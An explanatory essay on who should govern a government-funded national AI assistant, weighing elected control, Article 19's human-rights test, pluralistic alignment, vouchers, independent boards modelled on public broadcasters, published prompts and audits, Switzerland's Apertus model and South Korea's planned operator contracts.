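People who agree on all the facts about a national assistant can still disagree about whether its government has any right to shape it. Some think an elected government may adapt the assistant as it adapts schools. Others think human-rights law sets limits that elections can't remove, or that each user should decide for themselves.

### The case for an elected government

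Governments routinely adapt public services to national law and culture. They set the school curriculum and write the leaflets in clinics, and few people call that censorship. A taxpayer-funded assistant could be another such service, and voters can replace a government that runs it badly.

Leaving the assistant to a foreign company would not make it neutral. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that many language models lean towards the views of people who are male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "Silicon Valley default" for such preferences. South Koreans never voted for these preferences, but nearly 23 million of them used ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot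 this year* (2026). ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, also wrote in a document on security for its OpenAI for Countries programme that "working closely with the U.S. government best advances democratic AI".

An election holds a government to account only if voters can find out what the government did. A government that softens the assistant's answers about its own record changes the evidence voters use to judge it, so winning the last election doesn't give it permission to do this. Having parliament pass the assistant's rules in public and courts review them, as they do for schools, is a good safeguard for honorifics, benefit forms and most of the curriculum, but a poor one for questions about ministers, because the people who write those rules also benefit from them.

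### The three-part test in Article 19

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects the right to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, including from abroad. A government may restrict this right only if the restriction meets three conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, explains these conditions in detail in *General comment No. 34* (2011).

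1. A law must provide for the restriction. It must be public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and it must not give officials unlimited discretion.
2. The restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. No other aim counts.
3. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The government has to choose the least intrusive measure that works and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

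The Emirati ban on content that damages the state's reputation would probably fail all three. Nobody can know in advance whether a report on prison conditions damages a state's reputation. The treaty protects the reputations of "others", which the committee takes to mean other people, individually or as members of a community, so this protection does not extend to a state. If the government relied on public order instead, it would have to show how the particular answer threatened public order. The committee adds that heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism, and it has expressed concern about laws against insulting them.

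A filter against bomb-making instructions would pass easily. A harder case is the woman in Malta who asks ChatGPT for the addresses of abortion clinics abroad. Protecting public morals is a permitted aim, but the committee says a restriction based on morals must not rest on a single tradition. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar test, and in 1992 it ruled that Ireland had gone too far by stopping counselling services from giving women information about clinics abroad. Malta would therefore have trouble defending an order to remove the addresses.

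An assistant that answers questions on every subject is much closer to a public broadcaster than to a ministry's brochure, particularly if it is free and its competitors are not. The state pays for public broadcasters too, but the committee still expects it to guarantee their editorial freedom and to fund them in a way that doesn't undermine their independence. A government could object that it isn't restricting anyone, since a ministry doesn't have to print its critics' arguments in its brochures and a citizen who dislikes the official assistant can read a newspaper. That objection would be convincing if the assistant were only a tax office's chatbot.

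The treaty does not bind every relevant government. South Korea and Malta have ratified it, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have never joined, and China signed in 1998 without ratifying. Companies can still use the test. The Oversight Board applies human-rights principles to Meta's decisions, and it wants AI companies to publish how they will respond to government demands that conflict with human-rights law.

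The test is also easier to apply to refusals than to slanted answers. A lawyer can examine a rule that blocks a subject, but an essay that spends four paragraphs on a minister's achievements and half a sentence on a scandal may not break any identifiable rule.

### Letting each user choose

Most post-training fits a model to the average preference of the people who rate its answers, and treats their disagreements as noise. Research on pluralistic alignment tries to make models useful to people whose values differ. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this. Suppose a user asks whether her country should keep military conscription, and 60 percent of the population want to keep it, 30 percent want a professional army and 10 percent want no army.

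- An *Overton-pluralistic* assistant presents all three views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
- A *steerable* assistant answers from whichever perspective the user requests, such as a pacifist's or a general's.
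- A *distributionally pluralistic* assistant gives each answer as often as the population would, so it argues for conscription in 60 percent of conversations and for abolishing the army in 10 percent.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating surveys but would suit a national assistant badly, because someone who asks only once would most likely hear only the majority's view.

Presenting every reasonable view works better and seems technically feasible. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to do it. Deciding which views are reasonable is harder. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying the population, but if a government has suppressed an opinion for decades, few people will hold it and the survey may exclude it. Presenting every reasonable view can also create false balance when one side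 has much better evidence.

Steering gives the user the most control, and the best argument against it is that people will choose to hear what they already believe. One remedy is to let users change the assistant's perspective but not its facts. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes ChatGPT's settings for tone and instructions this way. A user could ask for a socialist or a libertarian commentary on the budget, but both should state the same deficit figure. This would limit the harm, although a commentary can still mislead through its choice of facts.

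Somebody also has to decide which perspectives to offer. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to exclude some, such as hate speech, and acknowledge that the choice can be arbitrary. If the government makes that choice, it could offer several perspectives that are all favorable to the president. The default answer probably matters more than the range of perspectives on offer, because many people will never open the settings, just as many of Chen and Yang's students never used their free tool.

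User choice therefore works best when the assistant meets a minimum human-rights standard and, by default, presents several views on contested questions. An elected government would still decide matters such as which services to connect, which languages to support and how much to spend, but it shouldn't decide what people can learn about its conduct.

### Several suppliers, or a voucher for any of them

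Competition is the easiest safeguard to explain to users. Han and Shin reported in the business daily Edaily that South Korea's three groups planned to start their trial services at the same time and compete for users. If Kakao's assistant gives a strange answer about a minister, the user can ask KT's assistant the same question.

The three services share some of their models, so they are less independent than they look. A slant in LG's model could appear in both SK Telecom's and Kakao's assistants, and a user who compared them might take their agreement as confirmation. Competition protects users much less from the government's choices than from one company's, because the ministry could give all three operators the same instruction, and comparing their assistants would then not help.

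A voucher that works with any assistant, including foreign ones, would go further. Users would decide which assistant receives the subsidy, so the ministry couldn't reward an obedient operator or punish a frank one by changing its payments. President Lee's coupons could work like this if the list of eligible companies were open. The UN Human Rights Committee says the criteria for broadcasting licences should be objective, clear and transparent, and warns governments not to use media subsidies to impede free expression. By the same reasoning, any assistant that meets published standards for security and privacy should qualify, whatever it writes about politics.

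The voucher would make little difference if only the official assistants could issue certificates or apply for benefits, because few people would give up that convenience for franker answers about ministers. The government would have to let every eligible assistant connect to its systems on equal terms, which would also mean trusting more companies with sensitive data. A foreign assistant would also bring its home government's influence. And a user who doesn't know that her assistant leaves things out has no reason to take her voucher elsewhere.

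### A board like a public broadcaster's

An independent board could separate the ministry from the operator. It would approve the assistant's standing instructions, handle complaints and appoint the person in charge, so a minister who wanted the assistant to give a softer answer would have to persuade the board. Many countries have governed public television in roughly this way for decades, though results have varied widely among them.

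Hanretty (2009), in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, compared 36 broadcasters in democracies. Nobody can observe every decision in a newsroom, so Hanretty looked at what happened to 266 chief executives and calculated

independence = 1 − (TOR + VUL) ÷ 2.

TOR is 1 divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays. VUL is the share of government changes after which a new chief executive took over within six months. If chief executives stay four years on average and a new chief executive takes over within six months of half the government changes, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or about 0.63.

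| Broadcaster | Score |
|---|---|
| SRG SSR (Switzerland) | 0.96 |
| BBC (Britain) | 0.89 |
| SVT (Sweden) | 0.86 |
| RAI (Italy), 1975–1993 | 0.81 |
| RAI (Italy), 1993–2004 | 0.42 |
| MTV (Hungary) | 0.36 |
| BNT (Bulgaria) | 0.27 |

A chief executive could also last a long time by obeying every government. Hanretty checked the 12 who stayed for more than 12 years and found little sign of this, except in one case at Italy's RAI. The scores also fit public opinion fairly well. In polls, only 4.1 percent of Italians thought RAI was outside politics, while 42 percent of British respondents thought the BBC was independent of the government, so even a broadcaster with a high score had not convinced most of its audience.

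#### Sweden and Hungary

Sweden's public broadcaster, SVT, has long been independent. In February 2005 it advertised itself as free television, with clips of Vladimir Putin and of Silvio Berlusconi, then Italy's prime minister. Italy's government complained to the Swedish foreign ministry and demanded that SVT stay out of Italian affairs. The Swedish government replied that it could not interfere with SVT's output, and Italy eventually dropped the matter. Hanretty points out that the Italians expected a government to be able to control its broadcaster and were baffled by the reply, while the Swedes could not understand why anyone would make the request.

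Hanretty's *Explaining the de facto independence of public service broadcasters* (2009) reports that broadcasters were more independent where they had stronger legal protection and where people bought more newspapers. Polarized parties and a partisan civil service made no significant difference, and Hanretty did not attribute the variation to national character. The law limits what politicians can do through appointments and funding. A large news market produces journalists with shared professional rules, so politicians gain less by replacing one with another.

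Parliaments can give an assistant's board the same legal protection. But the people who write system prompts and rate a model's answers have no professional tradition as old or as strong as journalism's. A board could publish rules for them, though the rules would take years to become habits they would keep under a hostile minister.

Hungary's public television was weak even before Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, came to power in 2010. Of the 14 directors in Hanretty's data, six stayed for less than a year and none completed a full term. Under Fidesz, the government took control of public media, allies bought up private outlets, and state advertising went to friendly ones, according to Mertek's *The Repression of Independent Media in Hungary, 2010-2025* (2026). By Mertek's account, Fidesz came to control about 80 percent of the country's media, directly or indirectly. Hungary fell from 23rd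 to 68th place in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom ranking. Vouchers would make it harder for a government to direct money to its allies in this way, because users would decide where the money went.

Fidesz has since lost power. In June 2026 parliament passed the new governing party's media bill by 145 votes to 39, and the terms of the public media's leaders ended (Teraz.sk, *V Maďarsku sa skončilo doterajšie vedenie verejnoprávnych médií*, 2026). On 7 July state television suspended its news programmes while the government reorganised public media to make them "independent and credible" (HRT, *Mađarska državna televizija obustavila informativni program*, 2026). For almost four hours, the channel M1 showed a black screen with an apology for untrustworthy information in the past (The Munich Eye, *Hungary Initiates Major Overhaul of Public Media with Broadcast Suspension*).

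A majority that can remove captured managers within weeks can remove independent ones just as quickly, even though the new government may well mean what it promises. Some countries try to prevent this by requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament to change the rules. That would not have helped in Hungary, where 145 votes are more than two thirds of the 199 seats, and Fidesz held a two-thirds majority for most of its time in power.

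Captured broadcasters are also much more common than independent ones. State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* classified 512 of 606 state and public media outlets worldwide as captured or controlled, and only 19 as fully independent public media. Many of the outlets that aren't independent are in countries where nobody would expect them to be, so Europe is a fairer comparison. The independent share there fell from 50 percent in 2022 to just under 47 percent in 2025, according to State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in Europe in 2025*.

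A board would therefore be worth having in a country like Sweden, which has strong legal protection and a confident press, but it would be a poor main safeguard in a country without them. It would also need more information than a broadcaster's board does. Everyone who watches the evening news sees the same programme and can complain about it, but a member of an assistant's board could not learn much from her own conversations. The board would need the system prompts, the training instructions and regular test results.

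### Published instructions, notices and audits

Publishing the system prompt takes almost no effort and prevents an operator from hiding a political instruction there, provided the published text is the one the assistant uses. Users cannot check this, but an inspector with access to the servers could. Publishing the prompt also reveals nothing about training, filters or search sources.

The Oversight Board recommends much broader disclosure. It wants companies to reveal and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training and fine-tuning to reviews before release and changes afterwards. That would cover a case like the Emirati version of ChatGPT, where the changes are in post-training. But if a minister telephones the head of a company, there is no document to publish. A contract could reduce this problem by making only written instructions valid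 and requiring the operator to record any others it receives.

A public list of restricted subjects, with the law behind each one, would let lawyers challenge the restrictions. The list should name subjects rather than exact keywords, since someone who wants instructions for a poison could use the keywords to get around the filter.

One proposal is to notify users when a restriction affects them. OpenAI has promised such notices for omissions that the law requires. The Oversight Board also wants notices when company policy or informal government pressure has influenced an answer, and wants each notice to name the country and the restriction. The operator's software should write the notices, because models' explanations for refusing are unreliable. But notices will not reveal slant that comes from training.

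An outside audit can find some of that slant by comparing the local version with the vendor's ordinary one. Suppose an operator has slanted the answers on 10 of 500 political subjects, and an auditor tests 50 subjects at random. The probability that the test includes at least one of the 10 is

1 − C(490, 50) ÷ C(500, 50) ≈ 65 percent.

If the operator has slanted only one subject, an audit has a 10 percent chance of detecting it. An audit is therefore much better at detecting a general political line than a slant that protects a single minister. Journalists and opposition parties could improve the chance of detection by suggesting subjects to test. The auditor should use ordinary accounts that the operator can't recognise, and the ministry shouldn't be able to choose the auditor or delay an embarrassing report.

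### Apertus, an open model from Switzerland

Switzerland has gone furthest towards letting outsiders inspect a publicly built model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models that the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built with the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The largest has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team released the models, versions saved during training, the code, and scripts for rebuilding the training data. Anyone with suitable hardware can run their own copy, which no ministry or company can secretly change.

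Somebody still had to choose the model's values. For uncontroversial subjects, the team used an existing scoring model built on Meta's Llama. For controversial ones, it wrote the Swiss AI Charter, 11 articles based on values such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. The charter affected the training in four steps:

1. Apertus wrote ten answers to each question.
2. Another AI model, Qwen3-32B, read the charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9.
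3. It then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them more precisely.
4. The training made highly ranked answers more likely.

The reward for an answer is its rank among the ten, which in outline is

reward = (number of the ten answers that score no higher) ÷ 10.

An answer that equals or beats eight of the ten gets 0.8. Because only the order counts, the best answer gets 1.0 and the worst 0.1 even if all ten scores lie between 7.0 and 7.2. A slight but consistent preference in the scoring model can therefore have a considerable effect. The scoring model, Qwen3-32B, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a Chinese model interpreted Switzerland's values. There is no evidence that this distorted Apertus politically, and because the materials are public, a sceptic could repeat the scoring with a different model and compare the results.

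The charter contains at least one political preference. Clause 7.6 tells the AI to encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". A campaigner who wants Switzerland to abolish its army next year might find that Apertus keeps suggesting a smaller reform. This preference is hard to reconcile with clause 7.4, which requires neutral information. The recommended system prompt repeats it. At least the campaigner can read the clause and object to it. She can also delete the line from the prompt in her own copy of Apertus, though this would not undo the training.

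The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. At least 92 percent of those with an opinion agreed with each article. But respondents had to judge each article as a whole, so someone who liked neutral information could not reject the clause about gradual change in the same article. The survey also didn't offer an alternative charter. The results suggest that most respondents found the articles reasonable, but they don't show that the Swiss would have chosen them. The team plans to invite the public to help revise the charter, which would be a better test.

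An open model also doesn't guarantee an open service. A government could train Apertus on flattering essays about the president and offer only the finished app. Being able to compare the app with the original would help citizens, but they would need the government to publish its changes to know what it had done. Many would probably also prefer a stronger commercial model to a transparent one that makes more mistakes.

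### What South Korea's contracts would need to reveal

South Korea's science ministry planned to sign agreements with the three operators in September 2026, according to Nam. The government's announcements about AI for All mostly concern chips, quotas, features and dates. The table lists what a citizen would need to see in SK Telecom's agreement to know whose instructions the company's assistant follows.

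| Term | What it should state | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Order of authority | Whose instruction prevails when the ministry, SK Telecom, a model's developer and the user disagree | Models from at least four developers may answer |
| Officials' instructions | Who may give them, with a dated public record of each one | Otherwise a phone call could change answers |
| System prompts | The full text for every model, including earlier versions | The wording may differ between models |
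| Restrictions and sources | Blocked subjects, the law behind each, and the websites that search favours or excludes | Users cannot see what the assistant never finds |
| Training | Changes made for the programme, and the guidelines for judging political answers | Upstage, Motif and LG train their own models |
| Notices | When users must receive one, and which software produces it | The law already requires a label for AI, but not for omissions |
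| Payment | What could lead the ministry to reduce its support | The state will pay part of the costs from 2027 |
| Commercial deals | Which companies pay to appear in answers | SK Telecom's assistant will contact shops for users |
| Conversations | Who may read them, by what legal procedure, and how often officials have asked | The assistant will also handle certificates |
| Audits | Who chooses the auditor, and a right to test the ordinary A.X K2 and publish the results | There is no foreign version for comparison |
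| Changes and exit | Who may amend these terms, how much warning users get, and how they can take their records elsewhere | The next president will inherit the programme |

Suppose a voter phones A-dot All shortly before the parliamentary election in April 2028 and asks for the main criticisms of the government's housing policy. She gets a mild answer about slow construction. The public record would show whether an official had asked for this, and the system prompt would show whether SK Telecom had told the model to avoid party politics. If neither explains the answer, an auditor could ask the ordinary A.X K2 the same question. A franker answer would suggest that the changes made for the programme caused the mildness, and an equally mild one would suggest that the model's original training did.

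If the payment term lets the ministry reduce SK Telecom's support because it is dissatisfied with the service in general, the company has a reason to soften the assistant's answers even if no official ever tells it to. The contract should tie payments to measures such as reliability and the number of active users, and state that political content can never be a reason to reduce payments.

SK Telecom could reasonably keep some details secret, such as its defences against hackers, and show them only to the auditor. The rest is harder to withhold, because the UN Human Rights Committee interprets Article 19 as including a right to information held by public bodies and by other organisations that carry out public functions. A ministry that refused to publish the contract would therefore owe citizens its reasons and a way to appeal.
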